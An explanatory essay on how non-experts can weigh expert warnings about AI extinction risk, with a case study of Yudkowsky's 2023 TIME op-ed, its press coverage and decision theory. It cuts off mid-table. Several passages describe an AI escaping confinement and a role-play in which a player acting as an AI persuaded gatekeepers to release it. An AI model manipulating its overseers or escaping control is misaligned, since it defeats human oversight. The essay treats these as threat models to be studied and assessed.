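# Decision theorists and researchers as public voices on AI risk, and how far their warnings can be trusted

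## How a non-specialist can judge an expert's warning

Since the early 2020s, computer scientists, philosophers, company leaders, forecasters and former employees of AI companies have warned the public that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Most of these warnings concern superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They also concern alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Some of the people giving these warnings are called decision theorists, after decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs about outcomes and how much it values them.

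Experts disagree on how large the risk is. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. A mean that far above the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates.

Few members of the public can check the arguments behind these numbers. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson observed in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that lay people mostly decide what to believe about science by deciding whom to believe. Philosophers and sociologists have studied for decades how to do that well.

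### The novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the standard version of the problem, in which a novice must decide which of two apparent experts to trust when they contradict each other. A scientist can test a colleague's claims against her own knowledge of the field, but a novice has no opinions about the field, or none firm enough to rely on. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use instead: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement by other experts, credentials and other third-party appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

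Arguments are of limited help to non-specialists, because only specialists can check many of the premises. But a non-specialist can still watch how experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman thinks the non-specialist may take this as a sign of the first expert's greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. Quick and fluent answers are a weaker sign, since coaching can produce them. This method also requires an exchange between experts, and someone who reads a warning in a magazine usually gets only one side.

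Counting the experts on each side seems an easy way out, and Goldman uses a little probability theory to show when it works. Let H be the disputed claim, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that another does. The two opinions together should move a listener according to how much likelier they are if H is true than if it is false:

$$\frac{P(X \wedge Y \mid H)}{P(X \wedge Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X \wedge H)}{P(Y \mid X \wedge \neg H)}$$

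The last fraction measures how much the additional expert's agreement adds to the evidence. If she would follow her colleague just as readily when H is false, the fraction equals one and her agreement adds nothing. Suppose a listener initially gives the danger a 5% chance of being real, and each expert would raise the alarm with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.2 if it were not. One warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 17%. A second should raise it to about 46% if the additional expert reached her view independently, but leave it at 17% if she would repeat her colleague's warning either way.

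Language models are an extreme example of agreement without independent judgment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. Their answers probably echo training data that include published polls of experts. Human experts also read one another's work. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds weight if she reached her view independently, or if she checked the first expert's reasons for flaws and found that they held up. A list of names seldom shows which signers did either.

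Goldman treats a credential as one more form of agreement, because a university grants a degree when the candidate has mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. If the examiners share a mistake, their graduates learn it too.

An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The direction of the bias is harder to judge with AI, because a company leader who warns of catastrophe may be hurting sales or may be advertising how powerful the product is. Goldman worries more about biases shared by a whole field, because they leave the novice with no unbiased expert for comparison. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suspect such a bias in AI (2024, *AI existential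 risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*). They argue that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This correlation alone doesn't show whether learning about safety research makes experts more worried or whether worried experts are more likely to study it.

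Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others do not, and a novice can recognize this without learning astronomy. But the method works only once predictions can be checked, and a novice rarely has access to the expert's record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

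### Kinds of expertise, and where they stop

"Expert" covers several different abilities. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish two that people tend to confuse in public debate. Contributory expertise is the ability to do original work in a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the field competently with its specialists without doing that work. Collins and Evans had in mind sociologists like themselves, who learn to discuss physics with the physicists they study but do not work on detecting gravitational waves. A good science journalist, or a philosopher who has followed AI research closely, may be in the same position. They can report a dispute accurately and notice when someone misdescribes it, but cannot run the experiment that would settle it.

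Neither ability requires a formal qualification. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, local sheep farmers knew things about grazing and rainwater there that the government's scientists did not, and the scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts. They group scientists who speak outside their own specialty with the general public. They also note that people just outside a research dispute often become certain sooner than those inside it, because they hear a simplified account without the daily counterarguments. A confident tone is therefore poor evidence that the speaker works on the question.

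In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes trespassers as experts who are competent in one field but pass judgment on questions in another, where they lack the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Most trespassing is less conspicuous, because many questions are what Ballantyne calls hybridized, meaning that they need evidence or skills from several fields. His example is what killed the dinosaurs, which takes geology, paleontology, climatology and oceanography to answer. The question of whether AI will kill humanity draws on at least as many fields.

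Ballantyne considers three excuses an expert might offer for trespassing on another field: that the field has nothing relevant to add, that the expert's own evidence already settles the matter, or that the expert's skills carry over. He finds that each seldom holds, and he spends longest on the last because psychologists have tested it. Skills transfer well between similar tasks and badly between dissimilar ones. In one study, researchers told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters answered with a number. They had applied a familiar routine to a problem it didn't fit, as clever adults also do.

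Ballantyne thinks experts can still speak outside their own field. They can learn the other field, work with people from it, or make a conditional claim, such as "if the biologists are right about this, then that follows." Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think such trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers allow, as long as the trespasser has a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. This suggests that a listener can check whether the speaker takes the specialists seriously on the parts of the argument outside the speaker's own work.

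### Anderson's public criteria

Anderson is more hopeful than Goldman. She argues that a person with a high school education and web access can judge scientific testimony well enough for democratic purposes by assessing three things about the speaker and one about the field.

Anderson's first test is expertise. It ranks speakers from lay people, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and finally the leaders of the field. The weight a speaker deserves rises steeply once the person regularly publishes peer-reviewed research on the subject. The second test is honesty. Conflicts of interest, selective use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents all count against a speaker. The third is epistemic responsibility, by which she means answering to other inquirers. A speaker fails this test by taking a claim to the press before making the case to experts, or by repeating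 a claim after a public refutation without replying to it. Last, the listener checks whether the trustworthy experts agree, using literature reviews, surveys and statements from scientific academies.

Her test case is climate change. Simple searches led her to a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists said that human activity contributes significantly to warming, and to a petition against that view with 31,072 signers. Only about 1,400 of the signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those 1,400 and found one active researcher.

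Anderson's criteria are harder to apply to AI risk. She advises lay people to suspend judgment until experts reach a consensus, and they have not reached one on AI extinction. Collins and Evans point out that political decisions cannot wait for scientific agreement, because politics moves faster. Anderson's rule about going to the press first also suits warnings poorly, since someone who sincerely believes that time is short has a reason to skip peer review. Her criteria still help rule speakers out, but they are less help in choosing between two honest, qualified researchers who disagree, which is the problem Goldman describes.

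### An event with no past cases

A deeper objection to trusting anyone on this subject is that AI has never caused an extinction, so no one has had the chance to learn from one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who were on opposite sides of the debate about expert intuition, agree in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it deserves trust only if the environment is predictable enough to have regularities and the expert has had the opportunity to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could spot dangerous infections before the blood tests came back. But when Kahneman assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well, and the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

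Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to probabilities. A forecaster can justify one to a skeptic by pointing to how often similar things have happened, by deriving it from a reliable model, or by appealing to personal judgment. The first two methods work for asteroid strikes, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones. Estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI have to rely on personal judgment, and a forecaster's record on ordinary events gives little reason to trust their judgment about such a rare and different event. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, likewise found more disagreement on topics such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical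 base rates to calibrate against.

The experts giving these warnings are not to blame for the lack of cases. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that nobody should test this hypothesis by experiment unless they are already confident that it is false, and that even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI. Dismissing every danger without a precedent would mean dismissing the real ones too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to support them when they warned against the fatal 1986 launch. Decision-makers have to work with rough probabilities when doing nothing is itself a choice.

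The comparison is only partly apt because the engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, which is closer to a precedent than anything available for AI extinction. Still, the objection undermines a confident 1% estimate of extinction risk as much as a confident 50% estimate, so it isn't evidence of safety.

### Five claims in one warning

The objection also applies to some parts of a warning more than others. A typical warning, "AI could kill everyone by 2030, so stop building it," contains at least five claims, which require different kinds of knowledge.

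| Claim | What bears on it | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI will soon be able to overpower humanity | Test results, trends in performance and computing power, models not yet released | Machine-learning researchers, staff of AI companies |
| Control: its makers will be unable to direct or stop it | Experiments on alignment, monitoring and containment | Alignment researchers, computer security specialists |
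| Consequences: an uncontrolled AI would kill everyone, as opposed to doing lesser harm | How pathogens, weapons, infrastructure and governments work | Biologists, military and infrastructure specialists, social scientists |
| Likelihood and timing: this could well happen by 2030 | The three claims above, plus skill in combining uncertain evidence | Forecasters, statisticians |
| Policy: governments should stop the work | Costs, enforcement, other countries' reactions, and what people value | Economists, lawyers, diplomats, and citizens on the values |

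No profession covers all five rows. An engineer who trains the most capable models has contributory expertise on capability and perhaps on control, but is usually a trespasser on pandemics or treaty enforcement. An economist may know about treaty enforcement but is usually a trespasser on capability and control. Decision theory can help people weigh a small chance of a vast loss, but the estimate of that chance has to come from elsewhere.

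The rows differ just as widely in how much the experts can learn from experience. New AI models come out every few months, so people who predict capabilities soon find out whether they were right. Control experiments give some feedback, but on systems weaker than the ones the warning is about, and there is no feedback on the claim that everyone would die. A good record of predicting capabilities is therefore a much stronger reason to trust someone's next capability prediction than to believe the rest of their warning.

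Philosophers have already broken the argument down this way. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) splits it into premises, assigns a probability to each, and reaches an overall figure of more than 10% by 2070. He uses numbers because they make disagreement more productive than a phrase like "significant risk" would. Someone who is 70% sure that AI will reach the required capability, 70% sure that control would then fail, and 70% sure that extinction would follow should put the probability of all three at about 34%. Carlsmith acknowledges that long chains of conditional probabilities invite biases of their own, that short ones hide how many things have to go wrong, and that a catastrophe could also happen in a way the premises leave out.

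A listener also may not be able to tell from a single figure what event the speaker means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a listener needs to interpret a figure: the time horizon, the assumptions about how people deploy AI, the evidence, and the endpoint. One expert may be estimating the chance of extinction by 2030 and another the chance of permanent loss of human control by 2100, so their figures can differ even if the experts don't disagree.

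Most of the argument between optimists and pessimists seems to concern the first four rows. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes statements by leading proponents and critics of AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, and finds that they differ mainly over causes and predictions, and less over morals. Disagreements about policy also involve values. In the study of 272 experts, the disagreement about who should bear responsibility for AI risks was largely about values, so more data would not resolve it. Anderson holds that scientists have no special expertise on value judgments. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can favor a halt because the loss would be so great, while someone who puts it at 10% can oppose a halt as unenforceable.

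### From a warning to a law

Warnings reach lawmakers in forms such as op-eds, which are signed opinion articles by outside writers in newspapers or magazines, and testimony, which is a statement a witness gives to a legislature in person or in writing. Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out more than others. Salience is how high people rank an issue among those they care about, not whether they agree with a statement about it.

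An expert's warning can influence policy through public opinion. An op-ed or a book draws news coverage, some of the audience comes to share the worry, constituents press their representatives, and a legislator decides that a bill is worth the effort. Mills (2023), in *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy*, notes that policy in a democracy inevitably responds to popular opinion and to constituents, whatever the evidence shows. Each of these steps can fail. Anderson reports that readers come to think experts are split when news reports "balance" a consensus with a weak dissent. People's values also affect whom they recognize as an expert. In a study she cites, researchers showed people highly credentialed authors who called global warming a high risk. Among participants with egalitarian and communitarian values, 89% accepted them as trustworthy experts, against 23%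 of those with hierarchical and individualist values. Even a warning that persuades people may not make the issue matter more to them, and a legislator has little to fear from voters who share the worry but vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

It is also easy to mistake an interested audience for the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event on AI risk at Harvard put the chance of catastrophe at 50.5% on average before it began, about three times the researchers' mean. Much of that gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

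Experts can also influence officials directly, through testimony, open letters, private briefings or advisory posts, sometimes without the public noticing. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes policy leaders who often defer to an overlapping community of computer scientists, technology executives and think tank researchers. When many prominent figures signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon presented it as the view of the experts, leaving out the deep divisions among them. Officials are usually novices in Goldman's sense, and his point about independence matters most for them. A minister who hears the same warning from an executive, a professor and a think tank researcher may have three pieces of evidence or only one, depending on how each of them came to believe it.

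## Eliezer Yudkowsky's op-ed in TIME, March 2023

On March 29, 2023, *TIME* published an op-ed in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of large AI models. He expected AI to kill everyone on Earth without such a halt. A reporter raised that prediction at the White House the next day. Many readers had probably never heard of Yudkowsky, and *TIME* introduced him as a decision theorist.

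### A self-taught researcher

Yudkowsky has no degrees. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago and left school for good after eighth grade because of chronic health problems, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of the *New York Times* profile *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). According to a hostile portrait in the New Statesman (2025), which draws on his autobiography, he left because of a burnout at age 11. He taught himself computer science and joined online groups of futurists. At first he himself wanted to build a machine as capable as the human brain. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who met him as a teenager, recalled that Yudkowsky seemed to think nobody else was smart enough to do it.

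In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The more he learned, the harder he thought it would be to build AI that cared about people. He published hundreds of articles about the danger on LessWrong, a community blog he founded in 2009, and drew many young readers with a long Harry Potter story about rational thinking. He also helped the industry he was warning about. In 2010 he introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became its first major investor. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI."

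Yudkowsky has written on decision theory and was calling himself a decision theorist years before the op-ed. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan asked what he told people at parties. Yudkowsky replied that, depending on the venue, he said "I'm a decision theorist," said he was a cofounder of MIRI, or talked about his fiction. The *Scientific American* blog that ran the interview put "decision theorist" in quotation marks. MIRI's *John Horgan interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016) instead introduced him as the institute's senior researcher and co-founder.

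Yudkowsky had little faith in legislation at the time. He told Horgan he couldn't see how any reasonable law would delay AI for long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous." On April 1, 2022, he announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%, according to a profile in *TIME* (2023). The following February he went on a cryptocurrency podcast, expecting "to be a tiny voice shouting into the void," and found that people listened. Friends also told him that when people outside the technology industry first heard of the extinction risk, they often replied that maybe nobody should build such a thing. He wrote the op-ed that spring, and recalls in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) that *TIME* gave him one day to write it so that it would still be topical.

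### What the op-ed argued

An open letter in the news that day asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Yudkowsky considered this better than no pause, but he refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

Yudkowsky starts from the point at which AI becomes smarter than people. He argues that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, and that a company could cross one without noticing. Current models are "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers," so their makers don't understand what goes on inside them. Researchers needed more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for AI to the models of 2023. He thinks that making superhuman AI safe, even in the minimal sense of not killing everybody, could easily take half as long, or about 30 years, while the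 pause proposed in the letter would last six months.

Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky argues that if people lose control of a superhuman AI, nobody will survive to learn from it. He asks readers to picture the AI as an alien civilization that thinks millions of times faster than humans and is at first confined to computers. He suggests it could escape, for example, by using biotechnology to build itself new manufacturing equipment. It could kill people without hating them, he argues, since "you are made of atoms it can use for something else." He concludes that if anyone builds superhuman AI under conditions like the present ones, the death of everyone on Earth is "the obvious thing that would happen."

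Yudkowsky therefore argues that governments should shut down all large training runs and the big clusters of GPUs, the specialized chips that AI companies use to train their models. They should cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, lower the cap as algorithms become more efficient, and track every GPU sold. Militaries would get no exemption. He would consider one for AI trained only on problems in biology, but would drop it if it complicated matters. If a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, he says other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also says nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

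### What his background covers

The five claims from the opening section are all here, and his background bears on them very unevenly.

On capability, the op-ed gives no date for superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky did not train large models himself. What he has is a theory, which he explained to Horgan in 2016. Suppose an AI becomes good enough to improve its own design, and each improvement lets it find another one *k* times as large. If *k* stays the same, a first gain of size δ leads to a total of

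$$\delta\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots)$$

The total levels off at twice the first gain if *k* is one half, but keeps growing until something else stops it if *k* is 1 or more. Yudkowsky expects the growth to run far past human level, partly because human ancestors became much smarter than chimpanzees without needing exponentially bigger brains. That is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level, but it doesn't establish the value of *k* for a machine.

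Yudkowsky knows the claim about control best, having worked on it for two decades, and Collins and Evans do not require a diploma for contributory expertise. But he developed most of his theory before large language models existed. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an article on the skeptics' website RationalWiki that predates the op-ed, criticizes his idea of a generally intelligent machine as starkly different from that of mainstream researchers, because he expects it to rest on some form of decision theory. The models that alarmed people in 2023 were instead built by training on huge amounts of text. When the *Times* reporter asked whether recent research had changed his mind, Yudkowsky said that nothing in the past 25 years had invalidated the underlying theories. He compared the question to asking a physicist whether new discoveries had changed her mind about rocks falling off cliffs, but nobody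 has observed a superintelligence as physicists have observed falling rocks.

One of Yudkowsky's better-known attempts at evidence was a role-play. According to The Spectator, in 2002 a person typing in a chat program played a dangerous AI and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. At least two gatekeepers agreed. This suggests that a warning alone is a weak safeguard, though it is little evidence of what goals a real AI would have.

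Yudkowsky is a trespasser in Ballantyne's sense when he writes about consequences, because the AI's escape route in the op-ed depends on biotechnology and manufacturing, where he has no special standing. His defenders reply that the route is only an illustration, since a much smarter opponent would find one that nobody had thought of. They may be right, but then the claim that everyone dies depends almost entirely on how capable the AI is, and his evidence for that is also theoretical.

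The op-ed describes the likelihood in words ("obvious") and supports its claim partly by citing "many researchers steeped in these issues, including myself." *TIME*'s profile later that year put Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of extinction at 99%. The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, so his view is far from the typical expert's. A reader who knew him only from the op-ed could easily have missed this difference.

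Yudkowsky is furthest from his own field when he writes about policy. Diplomats and military analysts are better placed to judge whether China would sign such a treaty, or how a nuclear power would react to an attack on its territory. There are a few precedents for the kind of strike he had in mind. Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007, and neither attack started a war. But Iraq and Syria didn't have nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky was prepared to risk war with countries that do.

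### The White House briefing

At the briefing on Thursday, March 30, Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked about the open letter. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, referred him to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had published the previous October, and to "a comprehensive process" already under way. Doocy then told her that "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute," whom he didn't name, had said that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die." He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good.

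The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter. "It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre repeated that there was a comprehensive process, and later thanked him for the drama. The next reporter returned to Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist detained in Russia, and called that "a little more serious topic."

Viewers heard that an expert at an institute expected everyone to die, but they heard none of his reasons. Doocy also left out a condition. The op-ed makes that prediction about building a superhumanly smart AI, and Doocy applied it to AI development in general. He then asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. The op-ed raises that possibility, but its argument about extinction does not depend on it.

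Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quoted the missing condition. It also reported that the National Security Council, to which Jean-Pierre had referred the network, had not commented after more than 24 hours. Other coverage was less accurate. Asher (2023), *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, in *The Independent*, wrongly placed the briefing on Friday and in one passage attributed the open letter to Yudkowsky's institute, though it came from a different organization. Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* also gave the wrong day and referred to a "looming robot apocalypse."

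### What to call him

The author note on TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page calls him "a decision theorist from the U.S." who leads research at MIRI. It says he has worked on aligning artificial general intelligence (AI that could do everything the human brain can) since 2001 and "is widely regarded as a founder of the field." Slashdot's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down* repeated this almost word for word the same day. Fox News and the Latin Times both called him "a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute," and the Latin Times also called him an expert in artificial intelligence. Business Insider called him an "AI researcher" (Bhaimiya, in *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*), and Futurism called him a "machine learning researcher."

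Futurism's label, "machine learning researcher", was the most misleading. Machine learning researchers build or study systems that learn from data, so the term suggests firsthand knowledge of models like GPT-4. "Decision theorist" is more accurate, but few newsmagazine readers know what decision theorists study, and some will have taken it to mean a specialist in judging risks. "AI expert" does not distinguish among the five claims.

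Goldman's point about agreement applies to labels too. Slashdot plainly took its description of Yudkowsky as a "decision theorist" from *TIME*, the other outlets may have done the same, and he had been using the term for years. The repetition therefore added little or nothing to what he said about himself, though a reader who saw the label in three places may have thought that three newsrooms had checked his background.

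*TIME*'s bolder claim, that he was a founder of the field, is better supported. The *Times* reporter, who finds Yudkowsky's views extreme, wrote that he "more or less invented" work on AI safety. The author note left out his education. *TIME* mentioned it in its profile, calling him a "decision theorist who did not attend high school or college." A line like that would have served the op-ed's readers better, along with a plain statement that most AI researchers thought the risk was much lower than he did.

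### The airstrike sentence

The web address of Futurism's article includes the words "ai expert bomb datacenters." The article quotes the airstrike sentence along with the sentence before it, so anyone who read it could see that Yudkowsky meant action by governments. The Latin Times left the airstrike out. On social media, many people called the op-ed a call for violence.

Within days, Yudkowsky responded on Twitter to criticism of the op-ed. In the text preserved as *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he wrote that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to acknowledge that politics rests on force. Orwell thought euphemisms let brutal policies win support by hiding the harm they did, and Yudkowsky did not want to hide the harm his own proposal could do.

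He gave a longer defense in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. He writes that he has never used the words "bombing datacenters" and that people who put them in quotation marks are lying. He argues that a law works by threatening force that everyone can foresee and avoid. He says he spelled out the threat because some treaties exist only on paper and this one had to be real, and because critics would otherwise have said he hadn't thought about enforcement. He adds that vague threats can start wars, and mentions a view among historians that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic warnings for softness.

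He also argues that private violence could not work even for someone who shared all his beliefs. Other companies would buy the chips a ruined company no longer needed, and other researchers would make the discoveries a dead researcher had been about to make. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people.

I think he is right about the misquotation. "Bomb datacenters" leaves out the governments, the prior agreement and the condition, which make the difference between a treaty and a terrorist attack. But some of his defenders go too far when they say he only wanted to enforce a treaty on countries that had signed it. The op-ed includes "a country outside the agreement." Bombing a country that never agreed to the rules is closer to preventive war than to treaty enforcement, and people who quote him accurately can still reasonably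 find that alarming. He accepts this openly in his 2026 essay. His main example there is North Korea, which he would have the great powers warn and then, if diplomacy failed, attack with conventional weapons.

### Borrowed authority

The argument against the label is that it lent a frightening prediction the authority of an academic field that has no findings on whether AI will kill people. Anderson's criteria partly support this argument, because much of Yudkowsky's work appeared on blogs or in informal papers without peer review. He does better on her rule against going to the press first, since he had been arguing with AI researchers for about twenty years before he wrote for *TIME*.

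His critics already disagreed about how much his education mattered. Horgan thought Yudkowsky's beliefs about AI were preposterous, but found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writing and called it part of his charm. According to DT Next, others dismiss him as an extremist or a crank.

His defenders point out that he worked on the problem long before most researchers with credentials took it seriously. In 2026 he called most of the prominent people who had since signed a statement on extinction risk "relative latecomers." Being early counts in his favor, because he can't have copied his opinion from a consensus that didn't exist yet. But the agreement of those who came later supports him less, because some of them got the idea from him. Altman and Elon Musk have both cited his ideas, so a listener who counts their warnings and his as three independent opinions is counting some of the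 evidence twice. Decades of work also don't guarantee good judgment about an event that has never happened, as Kahneman and Klein would point out.

The defenders' other reply is that an argument should be judged by its premises, whoever makes it. Yudkowsky made a similar point when Horgan called belief in a coming superintelligence escapist. He answered that some people will be escapist whatever the facts about computer science are, so their motives are poor evidence about those facts. He compared the question to whether there are goblins in the closet, which you settle by looking.

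This is a good reply to an insult, but it works less well for the op-ed, where he doesn't argue for many of his premises. His case relies on two ideas that he has defended at length elsewhere. One is that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so an AI would not become kinder as it became smarter. The other is that a powerful AI pursuing almost any goal could adopt strategies that harm people. In the op-ed, he reduces both to little more than the line about atoms. One reader sent the piece to four friends who did not work on AI and posted their reactions online. The first friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but favored slowing down anyway because experts took the danger seriously. Someone who reasons this way is relying on the author's standing, so it matters a good deal to them whether the label is right.

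### What changed afterward

The op-ed came up in the White House briefing room one day after it was published, which is rare for an argument that had been made mostly on blogs and in seminars for twenty years. There is no sign that it changed the administration's policy. Jean-Pierre responded by citing a document from the previous October and a process that had started before the op-ed appeared. Members of Congress were also discussing AI by then. Senator Gary Peters told Fox News that his committee had recently held a hearing on it and that he planned more.

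Its effect on public opinion is harder to judge. The open letter came out the same day with far more famous names on it, and people had been talking about ChatGPT for months, so the polls taken that April cannot isolate the article's effect. Yudkowsky's podcast appearances had already started in February. More invitations followed the article, including a TED talk and a podcast hosted by Representative Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, but he might have received them anyway.

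Yudkowsky claims very little influence for himself. His 2026 essay gives one example, involving a proposed national ban on new datacenters. He told the people behind it that a superintelligence in another country could kill Americans just as easily, and they later added limits on chip exports. He writes that he was amazed his words had "plausibly had any effect whatsoever," and he attributes that effect to a private exchange rather than to the op-ed.

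## What decision theory can and cannot say about AI risk

Readers might assume that a decision theorist who wants to shut down AI was led there by decision theory. Most of the field works with expected utility. A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the person choosing. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

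### A pause with a price

Suppose a government could pause AI development at a cost of 2 units, for delayed medicines and lost income. A catastrophe would cost 100 units, and the pause would remove a quarter of the risk. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe without a pause, then

$$EU(\text{continue}) = -100p \qquad EU(\text{pause}) = -2 - 75p$$

Pausing is better when 25*p* is greater than 2, that is, when *p* is above 8%. Someone who puts *p* at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, should expect to lose 5 units by continuing and 5.75 by pausing, and so should continue. At the survey's mean of 16.2%, the expected loss is 16.2 units from continuing and 14.15 from pausing, so pausing is better.

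These two people may have the same values and reason equally well. They differ only about *p*, and the calculation can't determine which of them is right, but it can show how much the other numbers matter. If the pause removed half of the risk, the break-even point would fall to 4% and both would accept. If it removed a quarter but meant giving up 5 units, the break-even point would rise to 20% and both would decline. People who argue about a pause can use the calculation to find out whether they disagree about the danger, what a pause would give up, or how much risk it would remove, and then look for someone who knows about that.

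Decision theory also helps people avoid arguments that ignore how a choice changes the chances of each outcome. For example, someone might argue that a pause is never worth it because it leaves us 2 units worse off whether or not a catastrophe is coming. A student in the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes the same mistake. She decides not to study for an exam because, whether she passes or fails, she will have had more fun if she didn't study. She forgets that studying makes her more likely to pass.

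The student's mistake is easy to see because studying causes people to pass. Philosophers disagree about stranger cases, in which an act is evidence of something it cannot cause. Most of Yudkowsky's work in decision theory is about these cases.

### Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

The most famous of these cases is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, gives the following version. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take only that box. She has already made her prediction and left.

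Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news. They take only the opaque box, because it is then 99% likely to be full and you can expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 if you take both. Causal decision theorists choose by what the act would bring about. Nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box, and taking both gives you $1,000 more whether it is full or empty, so they take both. The predictor has usually predicted this, so they usually leave with $1,000.

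Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third approach, functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. To predict her accurately, the predictor must have modeled that function. The agent and the model are like calculators on opposite sides of the world that give the same answer to the same sum. When she imagines her function producing "one box," she also imagines the model producing it and the million being in the box, so she takes one box.

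Another example shows how functional decision theory (FDT) differs from evidential decision theory. In it, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. On the standard evidential theory, you should refrain, because finding yourself smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. But under FDT you should smoke, because the lesion contains no model of your decision.

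| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
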